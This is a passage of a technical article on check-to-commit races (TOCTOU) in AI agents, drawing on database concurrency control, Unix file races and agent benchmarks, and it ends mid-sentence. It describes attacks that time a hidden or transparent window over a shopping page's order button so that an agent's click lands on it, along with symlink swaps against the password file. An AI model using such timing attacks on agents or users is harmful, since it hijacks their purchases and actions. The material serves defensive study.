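# The gap between checking and committing code and configuration changes made by AI systems

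## Optimistic concurrency control and the gap before commit

An AI agent is a language model that reads and changes outside systems through tool calls. It might edit files in a code repository, raise a limit in a configuration store or restart a job on a cluster. The runtime is the ordinary software around the model that carries out those calls and can enforce rules on them. A test suite, a policy engine or a person usually checks a consequential change before it is made. Every such check uses a snapshot, which is the system's state when the agent or its checker read it. Between the check and the change, colleagues, scheduled jobs and other agents keep working on the same system, so a condition that held in the snapshot can become false. The check-use gap is the interval between checking a condition and acting on it.

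Security researchers were already describing the hazard in the 1970s, and they now call the resulting flaw time-of-check to time-of-use, or TOCTOU. Database researchers also faced it when they tried to let many programs update shared data at once without making them wait for locks. Their method, optimistic concurrency control (OCC), depends entirely on a check made near the end of a transaction, before its changes are committed, so they had to work out exactly what the check must cover and when it must happen.

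### Transactions, commits and atomicity

Jim Gray, one of the founders of the field, borrowed the idea of a transaction from contract law. The parties to a contract negotiate for as long as they like, and then a signature binds them all at once. In a database, as Gray (1981), in *The Transaction Concept*, put it, the system state includes consistency constraints, which are assertions that have to stay true of the records. A transaction is a group of reads and writes that together carry the data from one consistent state to another. It ends in one of two ways. It can commit, which is the moment its changes take lasting effect, or it can abort, and then none of its changes survive. After a commit the only remedy for a mistake is a further transaction that compensates for it. (Git, the version-control system, also has "commits", but a Git commit is only a saved revision of some files. It can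 sit in a repository for weeks before it affects anything that is running.)

Transactions have to be atomic, which means they need two separate properties. *Principles of Computer System Design* (Saltzer and Kaashoek, 2009) explains both with an online shop that sells toasters. All-or-nothing atomicity means that if the power fails just after a customer clicks "purchase", the sale has either gone through or not happened at all. Before-or-after atomicity means that each purchase takes place entirely before or entirely after any other, so if two customers click at about the same time and the shop has one toaster left, one gets a confirmation and the other an apology. Database designers mostly use "atomic" for the first property and hardware designers for the second. If an operation has both, no other actor can intervene between its parts or see only some of them.

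The check-use gap is a failure of before-or-after atomicity, and shortening the gap does not fix it. Saltzer and Kaashoek make this point about crashes. Moving two disk writes closer together shrinks the window in which a power cut can separate them, but does not eliminate it. The same reasoning applies when another writer makes a change during the window. These errors are also hard to debug, because they depend on relative timing and seldom recur when somebody tries to reproduce them.

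Before-or-after atomicity gives a test for whether a set of overlapping transactions ran correctly. The set is serializable if its outcome matches what running the transactions one at a time, in at least one order, would have produced. The manual for the PostgreSQL database uses the term "serialization anomaly" for the opposite case, in which a group of transactions all commit but no such order would have produced the result.

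### Read, validate, write

Around 1980, databases usually guaranteed serializability through locking, in which a program claims the records it needs and other programs must wait to use them. *On Optimistic Methods for Concurrency Control* (Kung and Robinson, 1981) objects that this adds overhead to every transaction to prevent conflicts that rarely happen. Suppose a database consists of *n* independent objects and two processes each repeatedly update one object at random. Their updates conflict only about once in every *n* transactions, but every transaction incurs the overhead of locking. The paper proposes letting transactions run without locks, checking for conflicts at the end, and discarding and restarting the work if there were any. The method is called "optimistic" because its efficiency depends on conflicts being rare.

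Under optimistic concurrency control, a transaction goes through up to three phases. In the read phase, the program can read any of the live data. The control software automatically records each object the program reads in a read set, so the programmer doesn't have to declare anything. When the program first writes to an object, the software makes a private copy, adds the object's name to a write set, and applies that write and all later ones to the copy. Other transactions can't see these changes. In the validation phase, the software checks whether the changes can be made public. In the write phase, it replaces the originals with the copies, which can be very quick because it only has to swap the addresses that the objects' names refer to.

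Validation takes the program's own logic for granted. Kung and Robinson assume that each transaction, run alone on consistent data, leaves the data consistent. If *T*₁ to *T*ₙ are the transactions, each a function from one database state to the next, then the concurrent run is correct when some ordering π of the numbers 1 to *n* satisfies

*d*_final = *T*_π(n) ∘ … ∘ *T*_π(2) ∘ *T*_π(1) (*d*_initial).

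Each step in that chain preserves consistency, so the end state is consistent too, and nobody has to analyse how the transactions interleaved. To find such an ordering the software numbers the transactions as they finish reading. For every earlier transaction *Ti* and later transaction *Tj*, at least one of three conditions must hold:

1. *Ti* finished writing before *Tj* started reading.
2. *Ti* wrote nothing that *Tj* read, and *Ti* finished writing before *Tj* started writing.
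3. *Ti* wrote nothing that *Tj* read or wrote, and *Ti* finished its read phase before *Tj* finished its own.

The simpler of the paper's two families of algorithms, serial validation, uses only the first two. A global counter holds the number of the latest committed transaction. Each transaction notes the counter when it begins, as `start`, and when it is ready to commit the software does the following:

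```
enter critical section
    finish = counter
    for each transaction numbered start+1 to finish:
        if its write set overlaps this read set: validation fails
    if validation has not failed:
        write phase
        counter = counter + 1
leave critical section
```

A critical section is a stretch of code that only one process at a time can execute. The test checks whether the set of items this transaction read intersects the set written by any transaction that committed after this one began. The placement of the write phase matters just as much. If the software ran the loop, left the critical section, and then wrote, another transaction could commit in between. That transaction's number would be `finish+1`, so the loop would not have checked it, and the first transaction would proceed on an outdated result. Validation covers the data only up to `finish`, and keeping the write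 inside the same critical section prevents other transactions from changing the data after that point.

A long check inside the critical section keeps other transactions out, so the paper describes a way to do most of the comparison beforehand. The software first compares the transaction against whatever has committed so far, and it can repeat this preliminary round any number of times. It then enters the critical section and compares the transaction against only the few that have committed since the last round. Every version of the method still ends with a final validation and write phase that together are indivisible. A slow check can therefore run early, provided a short final check covers the time that has passed since.

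The second family, parallel validation, lets write phases overlap and needs the third condition. A transaction that has finished reading enters a critical section just long enough to copy the list of transactions that are still validating or writing, and to add itself to that list. It then compares its read set with the writes of everything that committed since it began, and both its read set and its write set with the writes of everything on the copied list. The write phase follows outside any critical section. This leaves a gap between check and write, as in the arrangement that failed earlier, but a transaction that starts validating during the gap finds the first one on the list and fails if the first one's writes overlap its own read or write set. Atomicity in the sense that matters here requires only that no conflicting change can get in between the check and the effect, so other transactions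 don't all have to be shut out.

When validation fails, the transaction restarts. A transaction that keeps failing might never commit, so Kung and Robinson let it rerun while holding the critical section, which amounts to locking the whole database. The scheme works well when transactions are short and conflicts are rare. For insertions into a three-level index with 10,000 leaf pages, they put the chance that one insertion would force a concurrent one to restart below 0.0007. Long read phases were already a problem, because the software can store only so many old write sets. If the ones needed to validate a transaction are gone, validation fails by default.

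### A worked example: the connection limit

Two services, A and B, share a database that accepts at most 500 connections. Each service has a connection pool configured to 200. An agent asked to give A more capacity reads both settings and correctly concludes that A can go up to 300, since 300 + 200 = 500. Before the agent writes its change, an engineer who wants more capacity for B does the same calculation from the same settings and raises B to 300.

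| Step | Event | A | B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent reads both settings and approves A = 300 | 200 | 200 | 400 |
| 2 | The engineer, after the same check, sets B to 300 | 200 | 300 | 500 |
| 3 | The agent sets A to 300 | 300 | 300 | 600 |

Given the information they had, neither the agent nor the engineer miscalculated or broke a rule. But no serial order of their changes leads to 600. If the agent had finished first, the engineer would have read A = 300 and found no room to raise B. The agent would likewise have found no room to raise A if the engineer had finished first.

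The damage may not show at once, because a pool size is a ceiling and the services may not fill their pools until traffic rises. When they do, connection attempts start to fail. Atlassian's *org.postgresql.util.PSQLException*, a support page for the build server Bamboo, documents the error PostgreSQL gives at that point, "sorry, too many clients already", and advises keeping the requested total below the database's maximum, with an allowance for connections reserved for administrators. (A careful operator would therefore not have gone to exactly 500 either. The example leaves the reserve out to keep the sums easy.)

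The same events end differently under serial validation. Suppose the transaction counter is at 41 when the agent begins. The agent's transaction has read set {A, B} and write set {A}. The engineer's transaction, with write set {B}, commits as number 42. When the agent's transaction enters the critical section, validation compares its read set with the write set of transaction 42. Both contain B, so validation fails. On the second attempt, the agent reads A as 200 and B as 300, sees that raising A to 300 would bring the total to 600, and has to propose a different change.

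The check has to cover every setting the agent relied on, including B. Confirming only that nobody had touched A, the setting about to change, would have let the bad write through, because the agent and the engineer wrote different records. Database researchers call this pattern, in which separate writes break a rule that spans both records, write skew. Repeating the sum just before writing would shorten the gap from minutes to milliseconds, but the engineer's change could still land inside it.

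The guarantee also assumes that every transaction preserves consistency when it runs alone. If the engineer had set B to 300 after the agent's commit without computing the sum, the total would again be 600, but the conflict test would pass because the transactions ran one after the other. OCC keeps correct programs from interfering with each other, but it doesn't stop a program that ignores the limit.

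Automation without AI has had serious failures of much the same kind. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption in the Northern Virginia* (2025) describes a process that checked only once that its plan for the database service's network addresses was newer than the plan in force. After long delays, it overwrote a newer plan that another process had installed in the meantime. A clean-up job then deleted the outdated plan, which removed every address for the regional service. The processes used transactions for the individual updates, but the check on the plan's age was outside those transactions.

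### The same flaw in file systems

Bishop and Dilger (1996), in *Checking for Race Conditions in File Accesses*, studied the security version of the problem, which they traced to two research projects from 1976 and 1978 on operating-system flaws. Their standard example is a Unix program that runs with administrator rights on behalf of an ordinary user and has to save data to a file the user names. With those rights it could write anywhere, so it first calls `access` to check whether the user has permission to write to that file. If so, it calls `open` and writes.

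Both calls take a path name, say `/tmp/X`. Between them, an attacker deletes `/tmp/X` and creates a link of the same name to the system's password file. The `open` call follows the link, so the program opens a file it never checked, and an unprivileged user can write to the password file. Several versions of the terminal program xterm had this flaw.

An exploit is possible only if the program leaves an interval between a check and an action that depends on it, and somebody untrusted can change the relevant part of the environment during that interval. The first condition depends on the source code and the second on the machine it runs on, so the same program can be safe on one system and open to attack on another. *Dynamic Detection and Prevention of Race Conditions in File Accesses* (Tsyrklevich and Yee, 2003) later described such races in terms familiar to database researchers, as sequences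 of file operations that the programmer wrongly assumes run in isolation.

The remedy depends on how Unix refers to files. The system looks up a path name afresh each time it is used, going from directory to directory, so anyone who controls a directory along the way can redirect it to a different file. A file descriptor, the handle a program receives when it opens a file, is tied directly to the file, and no other process can redirect it. Bishop and Dilger concluded that the flaw can occur when two calls use the same path name, but not when both use a descriptor or when the first call turns the name into a descriptor for the second to use.

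They tried the idea on version 8.6.10 of sendmail, a mail program with a long record of security holes. A simple script that looked for pairs of calls with the same file name reported 24 suspicious intervals, and manual analysis found that 5 were real. In the worst of these, sendmail looked up a file's permissions by name, delivered mail to it, and then set the permissions again, also by name. An attacker who swapped the file in between could make the protected list of password hashes readable to every user. Version 8.7 fixed this by using `fchmod`, which sets permissions through a file descriptor instead of a name.

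The lesson is to look up the object once, then check and act on it without going back to its name. This also applies to software work, where names like "the main branch" and "the latest image" refer to something different every few hours. But Bishop and Dilger note that somebody can either rebind an object's name or alter the object itself, and a descriptor rules out only the first. In the connection example, the agent referred to the right setting, B, throughout, but B's value had changed.

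The file-system literature also assumes an attacker who tries to change the environment between the check and the use. On a shared repository or a live cluster, the environment can change in that interval without malice, because everyone working there changes it as part of their job.

### From transactions to AI agents

An agent's work falls into roughly the same phases. The agent reads files, logs and settings and drafts a change, as in the read phase. Running tests or getting a reviewer's approval resembles validation. The runtime then executes the tool call, which is the write phase. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) draws this connection directly and places the old race at the agent's tool-call boundary, where a proposal based on observed state becomes an effect on current state.

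The correspondence is weakest in the middle phase, validation. In the 1981 scheme, validation takes the program's reasoning as sound and checks whether its inputs are still current. Tests and approvals do nearly the reverse, taking the inputs as given and checking whether the change is good. Even a thorough test suite that passes on Monday's revision doesn't show that the change will work on a later one. An agent pipeline can therefore include many checks without performing any validation in Kung and Robinson's sense.

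The other parts of the scheme are also harder to provide for agents. A database records the read set automatically because every read passes through it. An agent may read a web page, a shell command's output and a file through three different channels. *S-Bus* (2026), which rebuilds agents' read sets from their web traffic, could observe only 26.1% of the reads in its multi-agent workload. Private copies are natural for source code, where an agent can work on its own branch, but they are often impossible on live infrastructure. *CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a command there has to run against the real cluster before the agent can see what it does.

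A database transaction typically lasts milliseconds, whereas an agent can spend minutes or hours between its first read and its last write, which is the case Kung and Robinson hoped would be rare. An agent also doesn't notice on its own when a value it has read becomes stale. Lyu and colleagues observe that the value stays in the agent's context as a fixed premise, and the agent keeps reasoning from it until the runtime makes it read again or notifies it of the change.

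Optimistic concurrency control can miss stale reads by agents that only review the work of others. Kung and Robinson treated returning a query's result as equivalent to a write and required validation for it, since somebody would presumably act on the answer. Later database schemes often validate only transactions that write something. An agent that reads a ticket, decides "safe to deploy" and passes the verdict on has written nothing, so such a scheme doesn't check whether its reading is stale. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies in Multi-Agent Large Language Model* (2026) reproduced this failure with agents triaging tickets. Even a validated verdict is true only as of a particular moment, so the agent or person who acts on it later needs to do their own check.

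Early testing and human approval are still useful. Like the preliminary rounds in serial validation, they can do the slow work outside the critical section, but they can't replace the final round. Zheng and colleagues call it "preflight" when software reads the current state, checks it in application code, and then writes unconditionally. However recent the read, another actor can still change the state before the write. Holding a lock from the read through the write would prevent that, as would a conditional write, where the storage system itself tests the condition as it applies the change.

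Most AI systems check something before committing a change, so the evidence has to settle whether the last check is atomic with the write. If it isn't, the state the agent relied on can change just after the check passes, and the write can still go through.

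## Evidence that the gap recurs when AI agents act

In the Unix file races, the interval between the check and the use was usually milliseconds. For an AI agent it is often thousands of times longer, because the model has to work out what to do in between. *Mind the Gap* (Qian, Qian and colleagues, 2026) timed five agents that operate an Android phone by taking a screenshot, choosing an action and injecting a tap. On average the tap came 4.18 to 15.43 seconds after the screenshot, depending on the agent and the task. *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents* (Xu, 2026) measured the same interval on a desktop computer with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The mean over ten tasks was 6.51 seconds, and the range was 3.18 to 13.23. These figures cover a single step. If an agent reads a configuration file early in a task and edits it at the end, the gap includes every step in between.

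Meanwhile the old value stays in the model's context, the text the model works from. *When Agent Context Goes Stale* (2026) points out that this applies to anything changeable that an agent reads through a tool, from database records to the status of a pull request. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026), which classifies agents' failures, gives the example of a database whose columns somebody renames. The agent doesn't look at the new structure and keeps writing queries for the old one. Some of those queries fail with an error, which gives the agent a reason to look again, but others run and return wrong results.

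*Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (2026) uses the term "state drift" for failures in which an agent acts on an older version of a fact even though the current version is in its context. A runtime that refreshes the context before every step will therefore prevent some stale actions, but it can't guarantee that the model's next action follows from the fresh values. To guarantee that, something outside the model has to check the action itself.

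### When a change alters what an action means

Plenty of changes during the gap are harmless. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Atomicity for Agents*, give a formal condition for the ones that matter, written for agents that operate a web browser:

*s*_c ≠ *s*_u ∧ Bind(*a*, *s*_c) ≠ Bind(*a*, *s*_u)

The complete state of the page is *s*_c at check time, when the agent captures the page, and *s*_u at use time, when the agent's action reaches the page. The check-use gap is the interval between these two times. The action that the model chose, such as "click at this position" or "press Buy", is *a*. Bind(*a*, *s*) is the concrete element or value that *a* refers to if the agent carries it out in state *s*. The symbol ∧ means "and".

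In words, the state has changed, and the same action now refers to a different target or value. The first condition is logically redundant, because the action can refer to different things at the two moments only if the states differ. It is included to show that a changed page is not a problem by itself.

The file race from the 1990s fits the condition exactly, because "open `/tmp/X`" refers to the user's own file at check time and to the password file at use time. The connection limit fits less well. "Set A to 300" refers to the same setting and the same number before and after the engineer's change. The engineer changed B, which isn't part of the action. To cover that case, Bind would have to include the agent's read set, which is the facts that justified the action, as well as the action's target. Jiang and colleagues stretch their own definition this way, since several of their test cases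 involve a purchase that the user has allowed only under some condition.

### Ten browser agents on changing pages

Jiang and colleagues' benchmark, DynWeb, has nine purpose-built pages and five live websites. Each case pairs a plain instruction with a rule for scoring the outcome, and the purpose-built pages change on a fixed schedule while the agent is planning. The researchers tested ten open-source agents on three kinds of change.

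| Change during the gap | Example | Cases | Agent-E, WebVoyager, Browser-Use | The other seven agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layout | A subscription pop-up appears where the button to an article was | 5 | Resisted all | Failed all |
| Data | A ticket rises from $500 to $700 when the instruction is to buy at $600 or less | 7 | Failed all | Failed all |
| Expiring state | A one-time password lapses before the agent submits it | 2 | Failed all | Failed all |

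The three agents that withstood layout changes refer to page elements by their identity in the page's structure. Such a reference works much like a file descriptor. If the element has gone, the action usually fails instead of hitting something else. The other seven agents click at screen coordinates, which activates whatever is there when the click arrives. How an agent acts matters more here than how it reads the page, since Midscene, one of the seven, reads the page's structure but clicks by coordinate and failed every layout case.

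Such a reference gives no protection when the element stays the same but its meaning changes. The "Buy" button on the ticket page is still the same button when the price is $700. File descriptors have the same limit. The ticket case is also harsh because the page after the click doesn't show the new price, so the agent has no second chance to notice it.

Across all agents and cases, there were 125 failures out of 140. On the built pages, the change was timed to fall in the gap, so the score measures whether an agent has any defence once a change happens, not how often changes happen in everyday browsing. The live-site cases are more natural but milder. Two are rotating promotions on eBay and Amazon, and two are live prices for Apple shares and Bitcoin, where the agent fails by reporting a figure that is a few seconds old. All ten agents failed the case most like a shared repository, a Google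 Sheets document that several people are editing, where the agent's entry can conflict with somebody else's.

Jiang and colleagues then added a check just before execution to one of the agents, a sample application from OpenAI that had failed every case. When the agent captures the page, two standard browser interfaces start recording changes. One tracks the page's structure, attributes and text, and the other tracks the sizes of its visible elements. Once the model has chosen an action, the software carries it out if no changes have been recorded, and otherwise cancels it and alerts the user.

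With this check in place, no case triggered the flaw in ten runs each, and the check added less than 0.05 seconds per step. A system prompt warning to be careful about page updates, tested for comparison, made no measurable difference. Even with the warning, the model still chooses an action from an old page and performs it on a new one.

The perfect score counts a cancelled purchase as a success, whether or not the purchase would have been fine. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that refreshed advertisements and other benign updates will also set off the alarm. (Zheng and colleagues compared commit guards partly to measure needless refusals of this sort.)

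### TOCTOU-Bench

Web pages are an imperfect stand-in for repositories and configuration stores because they change all the time and an outsider often controls them. Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap* (unrelated to the Android paper), studied agents that work through tool calls. Their benchmark, TOCTOU-Bench, takes its tasks from AgentDojo, an existing test suite with simulated bank, Slack, travel and office accounts. They started with 97 tasks and kept 66, after removing those built around prompt injection and those that need fewer than two tool calls, because a gap needs both a check and a use.

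Lilienthal and Hong labelled the tasks by hand. AgentDojo supplies a reference solution for each task as a fixed sequence of tool calls. They looked in each sequence for a call that reads the state of a resource, such as an inbox or a calendar, and a later call that depends on the resource still being in that state. If a change between the two calls could invalidate the later one, they marked the task as potentially vulnerable. They marked 56 of the 66 tasks.

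85% of these fairly ordinary tasks contain an opportunity for the flaw. The labelling involved no interference, so the figure doesn't measure how often an agent would act on a stale value or how much harm that would do. Many of the tasks have low stakes. In one, the agent has to find the Slack channel where Alice asked about a coffee mug and reply that the mug is in the meeting room.

The labels come from reference solutions and don't depend on any model. Lilienthal and Hong tested the defences with GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and a current model might well do better at the parts that call for judgement.

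One defence rewrites the user's request before the agent plans. For example, "Check if file X exists. If it does, open it" becomes a request to open the file only if it exists at the time of access. The agent's own plans, labelled by hand as before, were vulnerable on 55 tasks with the original prompts and on 53 with the rewritten ones. Lilienthal and Hong suggest that rewriting made little difference because the tasks were worded so explicitly that they left little choice of tools. A newer model wouldn't help when the available tools are a read and a separate write, because a plan that needs both will contain both, however the request is phrased.

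Their automated detector uses GPT-4o to read the tool descriptions and label each ordered pair of tools that could form a risky check and use. The runtime then monitors the agent's calls, and if a risky pair comes up, it stops the call and alerts the user. The detector found 25% of the vulnerable cases in the reference solutions and 14% in the agent's own plans. Its overall accuracy scores imply that it raised almost no false alarms, so nearly all its errors were missed cases. The human labellers had also considered the request and the plan, which the tool descriptions don't contain.

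The third defence replaces a risky pair of calls with one fused tool that runs both, so the model doesn't reason between them. On the Slack tasks, the only ones timed for this test, fusion cut the average interval between the two calls from 1.70 to 0.07 seconds.

That is a large reduction, but it may not protect the model's decision. In the published log of the coffee-mug task, the model had already read the channels, picked one and written its reply when the runtime substituted a fused tool that gets the channels and sends a message. A fresh read just before a write helps only if something compares it with the read the decision was based on. Lilienthal and Hong present fusion as a way to remove the delay between calls, and they describe no such comparison. If there is none, the 0.07 seconds is measured from a read the model didn't use in its decision, and the time between the original read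 and the write is as long as before.

With all three defences running, the share of executed runs that contained a vulnerability fell from 12% to 8%. These percentages can't measure the same thing as the 55 and 53 plans, which are more than 80% of the tasks. They probably count only what the detector flagged, since 14% of 55 is about 8, and 8 out of 66 is 12%. If so, both percentages leave out most of the vulnerable runs.

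### Possible flaws and actual harm

Little research has yet examined the hazard in agents. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, a July 2026 review, lists two papers in its category for the hazard, TOCTOU-Bench and the browser study. Both show that agents are vulnerable to it, but neither reports damage to anyone.

Stale decisions occur even without an attacker. In *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026), the unvalidated ticket verdicts were stale in 3% of sessions with real language models. The paper doesn't present 3% as a general rate, and the rate could be very different for other workloads.

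The flaw has also turned up in a released product, the AI agent OpenClaw. OSV's *CVE-2026-43529*, an entry in a public vulnerability database, covers versions before 2026.4.10. Those versions checked that a script was inside the agent's permitted workspace, then read the script to validate it. A local attacker who could write to the workspace could swap the file between those two steps. The entry gives the flaw a low severity score and reports no attack. This is the old Unix race inside an agent's runtime. It occurs between two steps of ordinary software, so it would exist however quickly the model answered.

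For shared repositories and live systems, the evidence supports the fairly limited claim that there is a wide gap between checking and committing, and that the agents in these tests had little or no protection against a change made during it. How often such changes happen and how much damage they do depend on the system and on who else is using it.

### A narrower window under random changes

Fused tools and the browser check both shrink the gap without removing it. What that is worth can be worked out for the simplest case, in which relevant changes arrive at random, independently of the agent and of each other, at an average rate *r*. Let *w* be the length of the window and divide it into *n* short slices. Each slice contains a change with probability of about *rw*/*n*, so the chance that every slice is free of changes is (1 − *rw*/*n*)ⁿ. As the slices get shorter, this approaches e^(−*rw*).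 The chance of at least one change within the window is therefore

*P* = 1 − e^(−*rw*).

Suppose there is one relevant change a minute, so that *r* is 1/60 per second, and take the two TOCTOU-Bench windows at face value.

| Window *w* | *rw* | Chance of a change, per action | Actions before a change is more likely than not |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.70 s | 0.0283 | 2.79% | 25 |
| 0.07 s | 0.00117 | 0.12% | 595 |

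The shorter window is worth having because it cuts the risk per action by a factor of about 24, but it doesn't eliminate the risk. Over a thousand such actions, there is still a 69% chance that at least one change lands in a 0.07-second window, and an organisation that runs many agents could perform that many actions quickly.

Only changes to something the agent relied on count towards *r*, and one a minute would be a lot for a single setting. The assumption of independence is harder to defend. In the connection-limit example, the agent and the engineer may both be reacting to the same surge in traffic. Changes with a common cause tend to cluster at times when the agent is also busy, so the long-run average understates the risk at the moment of the write.

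### An adversary who can time the change

The formula doesn't hold when an attacker chooses the timing, because one change inside the window is enough, however low the average rate of change. If a page changes once, two seconds after the agent's screenshot, the change will fall within a six-second gap almost every time.

Attackers can easily exploit the gap in agents because its length is regular. Qian and colleagues found that each agent's gap was stable across repeated trials and different tasks. An attacker can therefore time the agent beforehand on a similar phone and build the delay into an app, which then needs no feedback during the attack. In Xu's desktop experiment, a hostile program running under the same user account waited one second after the screenshot and then raised a hidden window over the "Place Order" button of a shopping page. All 45 of Claude Opus 4.6's clicks landed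 on the attacker's window. The same attack worked on GPT-4o in 57.8% of trials and on Alibaba's Qwen3.6-plus in none. These rates were lower only because the two models clicked slightly lower on the screen, and an attacker who had profiled them could have moved the window to match.

Narrowing the gap does help against an attacker who has to guess the timing. After Jiang and colleagues added their check, about 0.13 seconds remained between the check and the click. This window opens when planning ends, and they modelled the planning time as equally likely to fall anywhere within a range. For an attacker who schedules one change in advance, the best possible chance of hitting the window is its length divided by the length of that range, provided the window is shorter than the range. Planning took roughly 10 to 15 seconds, so the best chance is 0.13/5, or 2.6%. In practice attackers did worse.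 A change fixed at 13 seconds got through in 2 of 1,000 trials, and one at a random time between 10 and 15 seconds got through in 3 of 1,000.

The agent is protected here by the attacker's uncertainty about when planning will end, which is the five-second spread in the denominator. If the attacker could predict that moment to within 0.13 seconds, the model's estimated chance of success would be 100%, even with the same window.

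The 0.2% and 0.3% from the browser stress test apply only to attackers who, like those in the test, can neither prolong the window nor find out when it opens. An attacker who can do both wins nearly every time, as Tsafrir, Hertz and colleagues explain in *Portably Solving File TOCTTOU Races with Hardness Amplification*. In 2004, for example, Drew Dean and Alan Hu proposed to make the file-system race between `access` and `open` safe by repeating it, so that an attacker would have to win 15 races in a row. They put the chance of that below 10⁻¹⁵, assuming that each race was hard to win. A year later, in *Fixing Races for Fun and Profit*, Borisov, Johnson and colleagues (2005) defeated the scheme in 92% to 100% of trials, depending on the operating system. They gave the victim program file names that took a long time to look up, and they watched the files' access times to tell which step it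 had reached.

A last-moment check also detects changes only in the properties it compares. Xu's defence takes a second screenshot just before the click, then compares the screenshot and the list of open windows with the earlier ones. It blocked all 180 attacks that changed something visible. It failed in 44 of 45 trials against a transparent layer that covered the page and redirected the order form, and it stopped the other attack only because of an unrelated flicker in the browser.

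Browsers have no general operation that checks the page and clicks in a single step. Automation software sends the check and the click as separate commands, and the page keeps running between them. Jiang and colleagues propose two browser additions that would close the gap. The browser could briefly freeze the relevant part of the page while the agent acts, or it could accept an action together with a precondition, such as the identity of the target element, and refuse the action if the precondition no longer holds. Many databases and configuration stores already support conditional writes of this kind.

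## Operations that join the check to the change

A storage system can join the check to the change in several ways, including conditional writes. These operations differ mainly in how much data the check can cover. The simplest covers a single value, which is enough for many edits but not for a limit that two services share.

### Compare-and-swap and conditional updates

Compare-and-swap takes a location, the value the caller expects to find there, and a new value. If the location holds the expected value, the system writes the new one. Otherwise it writes nothing and reports a failure. No other writer can change the location between the comparison and the write. Processors provide this as a single instruction, and many key-value stores provide it over a network.

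A successful conditional write shows only that the expected value was there at the moment of the write. For example, suppose a colleague raises a pool from 200 to 300, sees that this overloads the database, and puts it back to 200. An agent that read 200 before the colleague's change still finds 200, so its increase to 300 goes through. Programmers call this the ABA problem. The usual fix is to compare a version token, such as a counter that only goes up. A hash of the contents doesn't work as the token because it returns to its old value when the contents do.

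In SQL, the standard language for databases, the same operation is an update with the expected version in its `WHERE` clause:

```sql
UPDATE pool_settings
SET    max_connections = 300, version = version + 1
WHERE  service = 'A' AND version = 7;
```

If A is still at version 7, the database changes the row and reports one updated row. If another writer has already changed the row, it reports zero. SQL doesn't treat zero rows as an error, so the runtime has to read the count and tell the agent that its change didn't happen. The scheme also works only if every other writer raises the version number, including an engineer who edits the table by hand.

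PostgreSQL's *Transaction Isolation* describes what happens when two such updates target the same row under Read Committed, the default isolation level. The second update waits for the first to commit or roll back. If the first commits, the database rechecks the second update's `WHERE` clause against the updated row. A is now at version 8, so the clause no longer matches and the second update changes nothing.

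The database takes that fresh look only at the row it is about to write. It would be natural to put the whole connection limit into the condition:

```sql
UPDATE pool_settings SET max_connections = 300
WHERE  service = 'A'
  AND  300 + (SELECT max_connections FROM pool_settings
              WHERE service = 'B') <= 500;
```

But a single SQL statement isn't necessarily atomic with respect to everything it reads. If one agent runs this statement while another runs the same statement with the two pools swapped, both can succeed. Each statement reads the other pool as it was when the statement began, and neither waits for the other because they write different rows.

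An agent also can't treat "0 rows deleted" as proof that no matching row existed. In an example from the manual, a table has two rows, with 9 and 10 website hits. One transaction adds 1 to both while another session tries to delete every row with exactly 10 hits. The deletion skips the first row, which still shows 9, and waits for the lock on the second, which has become 11 by the time the lock is free. It removes nothing, even though a row with 10 hits existed both before and after the update.

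### Entity tags and If-Match

Many of the services an agent changes have a web interface but no SQL interface. *HTTP Semantics* (Fielding, 2022), the current standard for the web's protocol, defines a conditional write for them. When the runtime fetches a setting, the response can carry an entity tag, or ETag, a short string that identifies that version. The runtime then sends its change with a header such as `If-Match: "xyzzy"`. The server has to compare that tag with the setting's current one before it acts, and it must not make the change if they differ. It normally answers with status 412, "Precondition Failed". To create a setting, the runtime can send `If-None-Match: *`, and the write goes ahead only if nothing exists at that address yet.

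Under the standard, the server tests the condition after its normal request checks and just before performing the action. This order alone doesn't prevent another request from coming between the test and the action, so the server also needs an underlying conditional update or lock.

If a change appears to have been made already, the server may report success instead of 412, which helps a client that never received the reply to its first attempt. Fielding warns that this is risky when several clients send very similar requests without coordinating. If two agents each read a counter at 7 and write 8, the server could mistake the second write for a repeat of the first and report success to both, and one increment would be lost. Copies of one model working on related tasks seem quite likely to send matching requests. For resources like this counter, the standard recommends returning 412 whenever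 the precondition fails.

The largest weakness is that a server may not support the `If-Match` header. Thomson (2025) explained on the HTTP working group's mailing list that the standard's "MUST" applies only to servers that choose to implement the condition, and that most resources don't. A server that ignores the header performs the write and reports success whether or not the tags match. A client can test for support by sending a write with a deliberately wrong tag to a harmless resource and checking whether the server refuses it.

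Clients can also forget to send the header. The API standard in *concurrency control*, from the Welsh health service (GIG Cymru), requires servers to reject such a write with status 428, "Precondition Required". If a server follows this rule, an agent can't skip the check by omitting the header.

### Two valid checks and a total of 600

A version number or an ETag protects one record, but the connection limit covers two. Suppose two agents work on the pools from the earlier example, and both use conditional updates correctly.

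| Step | Event | Version check | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Both agents read A (version 7) and B (version 4) | | 200 | 200 |
| 2 | Agent 1 sets A to 300 if A is at version 7 | Passes | 300 | 200 |
| 3 | Agent 2 sets B to 300 if B is at version 4 | Passes | 300 | 300 |

The result is write skew again, with a total of 600. Both version checks correctly passed, because nothing changed A between agent 1's read and write, or B between agent 2's read and write.

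Moving each agent's reads and write into one database transaction may not help. Many databases run transactions under snapshot isolation, defined in *A Critique of ANSI SQL Isolation Levels* (Berenson, Bernstein and colleagues, 1995). Each transaction reads from a snapshot of the data that had been committed when it started. When the transaction tries to commit, the database applies a rule called first-committer-wins, which aborts it if another transaction that wrote any of the same records has committed since it started.

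First-committer-wins prevents lost updates, in which one writer unknowingly erases another's work. In the paper's example, two transactions read *x* = 100. The second adds 20 and commits 120. The first adds 30 to the 100 it read and tries to commit 130, which would erase the second's addition. Snapshot isolation aborts the first because both transactions wrote *x* and the second had already committed.

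The rule doesn't catch write skew, because it compares writes only with other writes. Call the agents' read sets *R*₁ and *R*₂ and their write sets *W*₁ and *W*₂. Here *R*₁ = *R*₂ = {A, B}, *W*₁ = {A} and *W*₂ = {B}. Suppose agent 2 commits first. When agent 1 tries to commit, the two methods run different tests:

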